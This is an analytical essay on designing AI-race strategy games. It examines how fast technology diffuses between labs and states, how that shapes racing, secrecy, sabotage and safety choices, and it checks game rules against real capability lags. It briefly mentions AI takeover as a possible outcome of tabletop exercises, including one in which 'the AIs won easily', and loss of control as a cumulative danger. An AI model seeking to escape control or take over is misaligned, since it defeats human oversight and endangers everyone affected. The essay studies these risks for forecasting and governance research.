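The follower reaches the threshold during the second turn. If the follower has enough chips, the leader's advantage more than doubles over about a year, and then the gap starts to close. The leader may be able to win the game in that year, for example by sabotaging the follower or imposing a treaty. If the leader has twice as many chips as the follower, the gap is seven times its original size after three years. An action that changes who has the chips, such as a merger or a blockade, can still make the gap start closing again.

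Designers who find endless growth implausible can make catch-up stronger as the gap grows, as Sytsma suggests. If the closure rate past the threshold starts at −20 percent and rises by 1 percentage point for every point of the gap, the lead levels off at 30 points. At that size, the closure rate is 10 percent, so diffusion removes 3 points a turn, the same amount that research adds.

A game with separate cards for papers, distillation, theft and hiring doesn't need a single closure rate. The designer can give the leader the bonus of a fifth of the gap and leave the cards in play. Whether the lead grows then depends partly on how well the leader protects its work.

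### Placing the threshold early or late

An early threshold makes sense if AI is already speeding up research a great deal, but estimates for 2026 vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites surveys of Anthropic's staff that put the coding speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. A study by the evaluator METR found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo's mid-2026 estimate was 2 times for coding, and the update also cites a private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole.

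When coding gets faster, research speeds up by much less, which favors a later threshold. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but software progress only 5 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

Kokotajlo's other estimates suggest a rough date for the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. He puts this at a 20-fold speed-up and estimates that the extra speed from AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. Going from a 2-fold to a 20-fold speed-up would then take about 21 months, until roughly spring 2028. The update puts the Epoch index at 161 in mid-2026, rising by 15 points a year, so the automated coder would come at a score of about 187. But the best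 public model had already reached 174 by November, covering half that distance in a few months. If the index keeps rising this fast, a game that starts in late 2026 could reach the threshold in its first or second six-month turn.

Rising scores alone don't justify an early threshold, though. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because more useful AI speeds up research. Scores did rise faster, but more chips could also have caused that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Choosing good experiments is harder to check, so AI may improve at it more slowly.

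The most direct evidence that a lead can grow would be a lag, measured in months, that lengthens after the leader's AI takes over more of its research. This hasn't happened among American labs, whose leads over one another still last only weeks even though they have all been using AI to write code. China's lag also remains within its usual range, even though its AI firms earn far less than the American leaders. This suggests that diffusion has so far been stronger than the loop from income to hardware.

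For two American labs, a late threshold, such as a superhuman AI researcher with a multiplier of about 25, fits this record best. The closure rate should then turn positive again once the second lab reaches the threshold, which at a lag of one month would usually happen within the same turn. For the United States and China, a designer can justify an earlier threshold, at the automated coder, because an eight-month lag gives the leader at least one full turn past it alone and the two sides have unequal access to chips. If the lag in months starts to grow before that point, the threshold should move earlier still.

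## How the assumed rate of catch-up changes the way players race

Fast diffusion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to rush, depending on whether it happens before or after someone completes the system that every player wants. Before that point, it can keep rivals close behind a team, which then has a strong reason to rush because a small burst of speed can decide who finishes first. But a team that expects rivals to copy its finished system within weeks has little reason to rush.

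### Diffusion before and after the finish

Suppose racing costs a player 12, in money or in skipped safety work, and each month as the only owner of the finished system is worth 10. Racing pays if

added chance of winning × months of sole possession × 10 > 12.

If racing adds 0.3 to the chance of winning, it is worthwhile only when the lead lasts more than 4 months. If the rivals are close and racing adds 0.6, it is worthwhile when the lead lasts more than 2 months. Rivals have more reason to race when diffusion keeps them close before the finish, and less when it shortens the winner's lead afterward.

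A game with a single speed of diffusion has both effects at once. Suppose the leader's research adds half a point a month more than the follower's, and the follower takes *m* months on average to copy a discovery. The gap settles at *m* ÷ 2 points before the finish, and the winner then has the finished system to itself for *m* months. To decide who finishes first, each side rolls a die, the leader adds the gap to its roll, and a coin toss settles ties. For a cost of 12, the follower can sprint, which adds 2 to its roll:

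| Average time to copy | Gap before the finish | Follower's chance without a sprint | With a sprint | Value of the sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 point | 35% | 65% | 6.1 |
| 4 months | 2 points | 22% | 50% | 11.1 |
| 6 months | 3 points | 13% | 35% | 13.3 |
| 8 months | 4 points | 6% | 22% | 13.3 |
| 10 months | 5 points | 1% | 13% | 11.1 |
| 12 months | 6 points | 0% | 6% | 6.7 |

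The follower gains from sprinting only when copying takes about five to nine months. If copying is faster, the prize doesn't last long enough to justify the sprint, and if it is slower, the follower is too far behind. If the leader sprints in reply, the odds return to where they started and each side is worse off by 12.

Players can behave very differently if the designer sets the two speeds separately. If the winner's lead always lasts 8 months, faster diffusion before the finish raises the value of a sprint from 4 when the gap is 6 points to 24 when it is 1 point. The earlier rule in which the closure rate turns negative past a threshold has this effect, so designers who use it should expect players to race hard just before the threshold.

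Leads between the top American labs have recently lasted about a month. In this example, racing for such a lead is never worthwhile, since even a certain win is worth only 10. With an eight-month lead, roughly the United States' lead over China, racing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.15. American labs race anyway, so they presumably want something that outlasts the lead, such as customers, or expect the final lead to be much longer than the earlier ones. A game about labs needs a prize of this kind too, or players will see no reason to race.

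### Secrecy, attack and free-riding

Besides speeding up, a leader can try to keep its methods secret. Suppose rivals would match a published system in 2 months and a secret one in 8, each month alone with the system is worth 10 to the leader, and secrecy loses it 30 through lower sales and slower hiring. Secrecy then gains the leader 6 months, worth 60, so it is worthwhile. If rivals can steal or rediscover the method in 3 months anyway, secrecy gains only one month, worth 10, and is not worthwhile.

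Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, because neither can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a new capability earns profits and creates danger only after a firm deploys it. They find that firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and that a slower pace is harder to maintain when rivals cannot see each other's capabilities.

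A follower that can't win by speed may attack the leader. Suppose the follower loses 30 units of payoff by attacking, has an even chance of stopping the leader, and loses 10 units for each month that only the leader has the capability. Attacking is worthwhile if the follower expects the lead to last more than 6 months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime based on this motive, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and the threat of sabotage would deter such bids much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

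*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects states to consider sabotage and physical attacks. Yet it argues that a decisive lead is unlikely, because catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward and current security can't stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. If so, states have less reason to race and less to fear from a rival that finishes first. But they might still attack if they wrongly believed the lead would last, so designers have to decide both how fast diffusion is and what to tell players about it. The argument also barely addresses the period before the finish, when easy catch-up makes extra speed more valuable.

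If copying is fast enough, a follower does better to stop its own research and wait to copy the leader's system. Suppose its research would cost 12 and produce the system 3 months after the leader, and each month with the system is worth 4 to it. If copying takes 9 months, research saves 6 months, worth 24. If copying takes 4 months, research saves only one month, worth 4, which is less than the research costs. Earlier rules that tie outside knowledge to a player's own research exclude the option of waiting, which real followers may have.

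### When two countries would both rather slow down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and get a payoff of *A*. The other gets *B*, which includes what it gains by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, to account for accidents, misuse or war.

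If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It is therefore worth the shared cost when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. When the left side is smaller than *c*, they face a coordination game, in which neither has a reason to leave the baseline if the other stays there. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it will incur *c* either way.

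Diffusion affects both factors on the left. After the finish, it raises *B*, since the loser soon gets the technology, and may lower *A*. Before the finish, it makes speed more decisive, which lowers *x*. With a shared cost of 12, invented numbers show how the game can change twice:

| Diffusion | *x* | *A* − *B* | (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow throughout | 0.20 | 60 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
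| Fast after the finish only | 0.20 | 30 | 9 | Coordination game |
| Fast before and after | 0.05 | 30 | 13.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability *p* each round that nobody has yet developed AGI. Meanwhile, a country earns *C* a round if both keep to the baseline and *F* if it accelerates alone. For countries that stick to one pace until AGI arrives, the baseline is stable if

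((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

In the first row of the table, the prize from accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 6. For both countries to hold back, *C* has to exceed *F* by only 0.67 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but by 6 if the chance is 50 percent. Fast diffusion during the race probably makes it easier for both to hold back, because a country gains less from accelerating alone if its rival soon copies the results. Tabletop exercises that begin shortly before the finish leave little time for this effect.

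The model makes some strong assumptions. The countries have equal chances and identical beliefs, and *c* is the same whether one or both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues also point out that the follower might have the advantage. If *B* were larger than *A*, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival accelerated, and each might wait for the other to do the work of discovery.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, cooperation gives both the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the contest less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root includes cumulative dangers, such as misuse and loss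 of control. Repeated play can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but hurts it in Root's, presumably because Root's players can also sabotage each other and fear a new weapon. A game designer therefore can't assume that more turns will make players more patient.

### What happens if labs publish everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Faster progress brings the prize closer but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. When three labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. If one rule set the same research share for all three to serve their joint interest, the transition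 would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. A lab's discoveries would also advance every other lab, so it would bear the full danger that its research added. This is the extreme case of fast diffusion. Gan notes that real releases come with delays, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals also read what they publish. If labs published only some of their research, rivals could still be close and a little extra speed could still win.

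Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest, while leaving each lab free to ignore the danger it imposes on others, would close over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Instant copying after the finish would have much the same effect, since arriving first would bring no special reward. This share falls to 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. It also depends on whether the contest or the labs' disregard for others is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

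These numbers are illustrative, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from an AI Futures Project example, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. If the transition were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead labs to devote that much.

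### When close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a fixed capability and lets it choose a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

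Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then get a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity (*e*) at 1 and a gap of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If diffusion closes 40 percent of the gap, safety drops to 0.48 and the chance of disaster rises to 52 percent. But a loser who will soon get the winner's technology should mind losing less. If diffusion after the finish also reduced *e* to 0.6, safety would return to 0.8. Fast catch-up makes this race more dangerous only if it shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than it shrinks enmity.

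Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, enmity (*e*) at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 67 percent if everybody knows them all. A public scoreboard may therefore make players more reckless even if it transfers no technology. When enmity is lower, the ranking can reverse between teams knowing every capability and teams knowing only their own, but it is still safest for nobody to know any.

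Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a more complicated answer, partly because their players can wait. In their model, two states are learning about a technology. Each turn, a state can keep learning, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

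In this model, a state that is far behind and has little chance of success waits, so the danger is low. As its technology improves, it may start to gamble on a version it barely understands, especially if it greatly fears losing, and this raises the danger. If it then catches up fully, it can get the same performance more safely, so the danger can fall again. When enmity is moderate, however, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because the follower starts to use the technology only after catching up.

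The difference from *Racing to the Precipice* comes largely from what a follower gains by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap only increases the pressure on the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower can also learn to use the technology more safely as it catches up. Stolen weights seem closer to Armstrong and colleagues' case because the thief's own knowledge still lags, while shared research papers could help a follower learn to use the technology safely, as Stafford and colleagues describe. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its results come from calculations for selected values rather than general proofs.

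Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the most powerful AI a state can build has some chance of causing a disaster each time the state uses it. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both states always use it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower waits, and above 20 percent, the leader waits too. A discovery that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting.

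### When a leader can trade knowledge for restraint

A leader may share knowledge on purpose to keep a rival out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader passes on older discoveries as long as the follower stops pursuing transformative AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power in return for their giving up nuclear weapons. The follower gets free knowledge, and the leader removes a competitor that might have overtaken it or caused an accident. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

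The size of the gap between the leader and the follower determines whether they can agree to stop racing. In one worked case, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead sees no need to share, but at a gap of two both accept a deal. When everyday AI advances are worth less, a follower far enough behind may drop out without a deal. Paying the follower in cash works less well than sharing, because a leader that is far ahead has no reason to keep paying, and a follower that expects this won't agree to stop.

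With a high automatic closure rate, the follower would have little reason to bargain because it would get the knowledge anyway. Designers who want players to negotiate over technology should let the leader control much of the diffusion. The leader could then offer, for example, a 40 percent closure rate in exchange for inspections.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, companies almost always began to race when all research was public, and they favored projects that would speed up later research. This fits the idea that diffusion before the finish encourages racing. But the rules mostly leave out the opposite effect, in which diffusion after the finish discourages racing by reducing the prize, because the game usually ends around the time a team develops transformative AI. The designers also built the game so that companies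 would race ahead unless governments acted early.

Several teams often finished together on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to ruin the ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would fall to 64 percent with two teams and 51 percent with three. Players can miss this further risk of fast diffusion if they think only about who comes first.

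In quite a few games, the runner-up, usually an alliance of a state and its companies, attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Some attacks were cyber operations to halt the leader's research or steal it. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly because of competition over chips. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried about attacks by losing states. They now think a treaty guaranteeing each state's independence after the race is often necessary for a good outcome. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a treaty would reduce enmity without changing the gap.

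A late theft could overturn the order of the race. Often one alliance led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn gave the thief a chance to finish too. Some thefts led to negotiations and others to further attacks. Sometimes nobody reacted, and both sides rolled for safety. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pulls away again after a theft, but a theft on the last turn leaves the leader no time to do so.

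No team in these games delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Companies heading for transformative AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Many of the players knew about AI risk, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Players may deploy on the last turn of a four-hour game because they want to find out what happens, but real executives would have to live with the result.

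The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly usually broke down. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity defected. Under Abraham and colleagues' condition, a team that could still win by a large margin would be expected to defect. The condition can't be used to explain any particular case, because nobody measured how much the players valued a lead.

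### A cautious China and a worried White House

In one version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, American leaders took the danger of an AI takeover seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the capable and cautious leaders, who also refused to accept American dominance. The American government and the leading lab carried on, and the AIs won easily.

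The exercise began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up or build a coalition. China was ahead in safety and put its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had little to offer a leader that was unwilling to stop. Even friendly countries such as Brazil were afraid to support its proposal. China's position resembles the case in Stafford and Trager's model where the gap is too large for a bargain, though another Chinese team might have bargained harder from the start. Missile strikes later destroyed many data centres, so each month of new chips from Taiwan became a larger share of the world's computing power. A designer who allows such attacks should track the supply of new chips as well as existing stocks.

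In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Predd and colleagues add that carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. The exercise did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already favored confrontation may have found it easier to believe in a lasting advantage.

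### How falling behind affects risk-taking

A simpler experiment gives better evidence about how being ahead or behind affects players' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 people who played in pairs. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

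The original hypotheses were not supported, as neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference. In a later analysis, the opponent's last move had the strongest influence. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter.

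That effect of position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead also did not make an Unsafe choice less likely if the player had just chosen Unsafe. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, with no diffusion, and only the player who took the risk faced the danger. The experiment suggests that a follower may respond to a gap by taking risks, but it doesn't show whether a higher closure rate would stop this.

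### Why the games can't isolate diffusion

None of these exercises compared groups that played the same game with different rates of diffusion. In Intelligence Rising, teams that published their research also made many other choices, and the facilitator's rulings varied. The two AI Futures versions differed in who wanted a pause, which may matter much more than how quickly technology spreads.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who also designed the game, recorded what happened on a form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They mostly describe patterns with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. A colleague who had not run any of the games helped them compare notes, but each still relied heavily on memory.

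The players also differed from typical officials and executives. The facilitators ran most games with groups that had arranged to play, and found these groups largely by word of mouth. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge may have made some actions more realistic, but players who expect an AI race may also be quicker to start one.

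### An experiment that changes only the rate of catch-up

An experiment could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game and randomly assign each pair of players to one of four conditions. Before the finish, there would be either no diffusion or fast diffusion, in which a computer closes 40 percent of the gap between the players at the start of each round. After the finish, copying would take either 2 or 8 months. One player in each pair would start 3 steps ahead. If the trailing player played Unsafe while the leader played Safe, the trailing player would overtake in the seventh round without diffusion and in the third with fast diffusion.

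The total prize should be the same in all four conditions. Suppose the finished system earns 10 a month for 12 months. The winner keeps everything until the loser copies the system, and then they split the income:

| Time to copy after the finish | Winner gets | Loser gets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 8 months | 100 | 20 | 80 |

If the earlier reasoning is right, players will probably choose Unsafe most often when diffusion is fast before the finish and copying is slow after it, and least often when those speeds are reversed. The experiment should make each Unsafe choice add to the chance of a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, because the original game's private risk leaves out the danger to others. Players should know the diffusion rules and answer a few questions about them before they start.

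About 200 pairs would probably be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in Unsafe choices from either kind of diffusion, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs. Testing whether the effect of one kind depends on the other would take about 800 pairs. A second round could let players buy secrecy, attack the leader or stop research and wait, but adding these options at the start would make the basic result harder to interpret.

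*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same basic race, including a version with more than two companies. Language models could be a cheap way to find mistakes in the rules, but they couldn't replace human players in the main experiment because they tended to follow more extreme strategies than people.

A tabletop version would be more realistic but much slower. Facilitators would have to follow written diffusion rules, and someone who didn't know which rules a group had used should count the attacks and delays from transcripts. To detect a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the share of sessions with an attack on the leader, researchers would need about 23 sessions under each set of rules, or 46 in all. That is slightly more than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising reported on from four years of play.

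## Checking whether a game makes leads last too long or too briefly

Any designer can compare a game's leads with real ones, though most can't run 46 controlled sessions. The designer lists the dates on which real developers reached a series of capability levels, runs the game's catch-up rule from the same starting point, and compares the two sets of lags. The designer then changes the closure rate to see which of the game's lessons still hold. Labs and states need separate comparisons.

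### Listing the real lags

Evenly spaced scores make better levels than the scores of famous models, because a designer could choose models that give the result they want. The table below sets a level at every fifth point on the Epoch index, with dates from Epoch AI's scores up to 2 August 2026.

| Score | First American lab | Second American lab | First Chinese lab | Lag between labs | Lag between countries |
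|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, February 2024 | Alibaba, June 2024 | 11.6 months | 14.8 months |
| 130 | Anthropic, June 2024 | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 135 | OpenAI, September 2024 | Google, December 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 140 | OpenAI, December 2024 | Anthropic, February 2025 | DeepSeek, May 2025 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
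| 145 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, June 2025 | Moonshot, November 2025 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 150 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google, November 2025 | Z.ai, April 2026 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 155 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Moonshot, July 2026 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 160 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | None by 2 August | 1.5 | At least 3.3 |

The median lag is 2.9 months between labs and 6.7 months between countries. The averages are higher, at 3.8 and 7.5 months, because GPT-4 went unmatched for a long time. Epoch AI measured the lag between the two countries on every day up to December 2025 and got a similar average of seven months. The unfinished lag in the last row should stay on the list, since leaving out such lags makes leads look shorter than they are.

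The lag between labs is longer here than the 29-day median for recent record holders because that median counted every change at the top, including leads of a fraction of a point, while levels 5 points apart mostly reflect larger advances. OpenAI reached seven of the eight levels first, usually by a few months. A game in which the same lab often leads is therefore realistic, as long as its rivals soon catch up.

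A small difference in score can move a date by weeks or months. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model that scored 144.99, so China's date for reaching 145 falls in November. To check for this effect, a designer can raise every level by 2.5 points and make the list again. The medians are then 2.4 months for labs and 5.7 months for countries, close enough to those in the first list to be useful.

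### Running the rule from the same start

Under the earlier rule, diffusion closes 40 percent of the gap every six-month turn. In late September 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best American score was 136.6 and the best Chinese score was 129.1. Suppose the American side gains 7 points a turn from its own research, which matches the real pace of 14 points a year. If the Chinese side gains 3.4 points a turn from its own research, diffusion will hold the gap at 9 points in the long run.

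| Score | Real lag | Lag under the rule | Lag players see at the ends of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5.3 months | 7.2 months | 6 months |
| 145 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 150 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 155 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 6 |

The rule gives an average lag of 7.4 months, close to the real 6.8. But its lags are nearly identical, while the real ones differ by almost three months, or by more than ten if the list goes back to GPT-4. Players would soon learn to predict when China will catch up. The shortest and longest lags are worth comparing as well as the average, because a rule that produced only ties and 14-month leads could also have the right average.

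A game can add the missing variation with dice. Each turn, the American side could roll two dice, which average 7, and the Chinese side one, which averages 3.5, with the same closure rate. The gap would then be 5 to 12 points, or roughly four to ten months, about two thirds of the time. Six of the seven completed lags between countries fall in that range. The Chinese side would be ahead only about 1 percent of the time.

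For two American labs, three-month turns work better. If each lab rolls one die a turn, it gains 14 points a year on average. A closure rate of 40 percent per six months becomes about 23 percent per turn. The labs are then about 3 points, or 2.6 months, apart on average, which is close to the real median.

These rules passed partly because the 9-point gap and the pace of research came from recent data. For a stricter test, a designer could tune a rule on the levels up to 145 and see whether it predicts the lags at 150 and 155.

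### Changing the closure rate

Several closure rates can fit the same record, so the designer should find out which of the game's lessons depend on the rate chosen. In the table below, the leader starts 9 points ahead and gains 7 points a turn. The follower's own research is set so that the gap would stay at 9 points if nobody changed anything.

| Closure rate per six months | Follower's own research | Leader pauses for six months | Leader pauses for a year | Diffusion stops for two years |
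|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 points | Leader 2 points ahead | Follower 3.6 points ahead | Leader 16 points ahead |
| 40% | 3.4 | Leader 2 points ahead | Follower 2.2 points ahead | Leader 23 points ahead |
| 60% | 1.6 | Leader 2 points ahead | Follower 0.8 points ahead | Leader 31 points ahead |

A game meant to teach that the leader can safely pause for six months but not for a year can use any of the three closure rates. If the game is meant to teach that good security produces a two-year lead, the result depends on the rate. At 14 points a year, two years without diffusion produce a lead of 14 months at the lowest closure rate and 26 months at the highest. The facilitator should tell players that this result comes largely from an assumption.

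A game that makes leads last too long or too briefly can result in bad advice. RAND's report on decisive economic advantage warns that people who misjudge the situation may overreact to passing leads or overlook the conditions that make leads last. A group that plays only the 60 percent version could easily overreact, while a group that never sees diffusion stop could overlook those conditions.

### How turn length stretches a lead

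Suppose a game has two-year turns, as Intelligence Rising does, and followers can copy a discovery only in the turn after the leader makes it. The shortest possible lead is then 24 months. Real lags have averaged about 4 months for open-weight models, by Epoch's lenient measure, and 7 months for China, so the game's shortest lead is 3.4 to 6 times too long. With one-year turns, it would still be 1.7 to 3 times too long.

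The dice in Intelligence Rising show how much this matters even when ties are possible. In the earlier example, Alphabet puts four talents on a technology and Tencent puts two, both working in secret. They tie 49 percent of the time. When Alphabet is first, Tencent needs another 43 months on average, and when Tencent is first, Alphabet needs another 30. Counting ties as zero, the average lag is

0.39 × 43 + 0.12 × 30 = 20 months.

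That is almost three times the real average between the two countries. If the same dice represented two American labs, it would be more than five times the real average. Publication, theft and independent discoveries shorten the lags in actual sessions, but a lag can still only be zero, two years, four years or longer, while every real lag in the first table falls between zero and two years.

Long turns wouldn't distort the average lead if the game tracked when discoveries happen within a turn. A seven-month lag has a 7 in 24 chance, or 29 percent, of running past the end of a two-year turn. If the game recorded a full turn's lead in those cases and a tie in the rest, the average would still be seven months. This is only a partial solution, because players would still see many ties and a few two-year leads.

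#### Shorter turns late in the game

A designer can keep two-year turns for the early game and switch to six-month turns once any team reaches the third of the tree's four levels. A follower that copies in the next turn is then six months behind. That lag suits the United States and China but is too long for two American labs, which would need three-month turns.

The chance of success per turn has to fall when turns get shorter. A talent with a 33 percent chance of success in two years has a chance of

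1 − (2/3)^(1/4) = 9.6 percent

in six months, or about a 10 on a ten-sided die. If the designer forgets this change, research suddenly runs four times as fast. Budgets also need adjusting, and more turns take more time at the table. The designer might therefore start the game a few years later to fit it into the usual four hours.

#### Copying within a turn

The other fix keeps the two-year turns and gives each discovery a date. When a team makes a discovery, the facilitator rolls a die and multiplies the result by 4 to get the month of the turn in which it occurs. A foreign rival with enough research capacity gets a copy 8 months later, and a lab in the same country gets one 4 months later. If the copy arrives within the same turn, the rival has the discovery before the next turn begins.

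On a roll of 1 to 4, a foreign rival catches up within the turn, and on a 5 or 6 the leader carries its advantage into the next one. The lead therefore carries over a third of the time, which is how often an eight-month lag should cross the end of a two-year turn. A domestic rival remains behind only on a 6. The leader should still benefit from its months alone with the capability, so it could resolve one of its two policy actions before any rival receives the copy.

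### Features that make leads last too long

A game with one lab per country removes the rivals who usually catch up first. At every level in the first table that a Chinese lab reached, a second American lab had reached it earlier. When Z.ai became the first Chinese lab to pass 150 in April 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had already done so, and Meta followed a day later. Without domestic rivals, OpenAI would have had that level to itself for 8 months instead of 3.4. In such a game, the American company sells at monopoly prices and can agree to a pause without worrying about domestic competitors, and the American government never has to consider which of its companies would break the agreement.

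If secrecy has no drawback and nothing leaks, players keep everything secret. A team can then reveal a finished system on the last turn, when rivals have had no warning and can't respond. The facilitator can check for this by counting how many secret discoveries stay exclusive for more than a year. If most do, the game needs the rules for hiring, theft and learning from products, or a drawback to secrecy.

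Leaving out open-weight releases mainly affects weaker players, who fall further behind every turn and can do little except pick a side. In reality, they could run a model less than a year behind the best one, and some could build on it. Thinking Machines, which used a Chinese open model for some of its early training data, reached a score of 150 in July 2026, eleven months after OpenAI did. In a game without open releases, such a company would probably never catch up that far.

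### Features that make leads too brief

Some games track only the models that everyone can use. In these games, the leader never has a better system in reserve, and players can see the state of the race on a public scoreboard. Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 scores at 161, may have made Anthropic the first lab past 160, since its staff had a version two months before any public model reached that score. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put China less than two months behind among public models but about six months behind when Mythos was included. That comparison rests on two models and a guess about Chinese testing times, but it shows how much the measured gap can change when models that aren't public are counted.

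A copied capability is also less useful to a player with few chips. scaling01 points out that in a serious conflict it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older ones, since chips determine how many copies of a model can run and how fast. If a game leaves this out, theft is too powerful, because the thief catches up at once and a theft on the last turn produces a tie. A simple fix is to let each player run AI workers in proportion to its chips, so that a leader with ten times as many chips gets ten times as much work from the same model.

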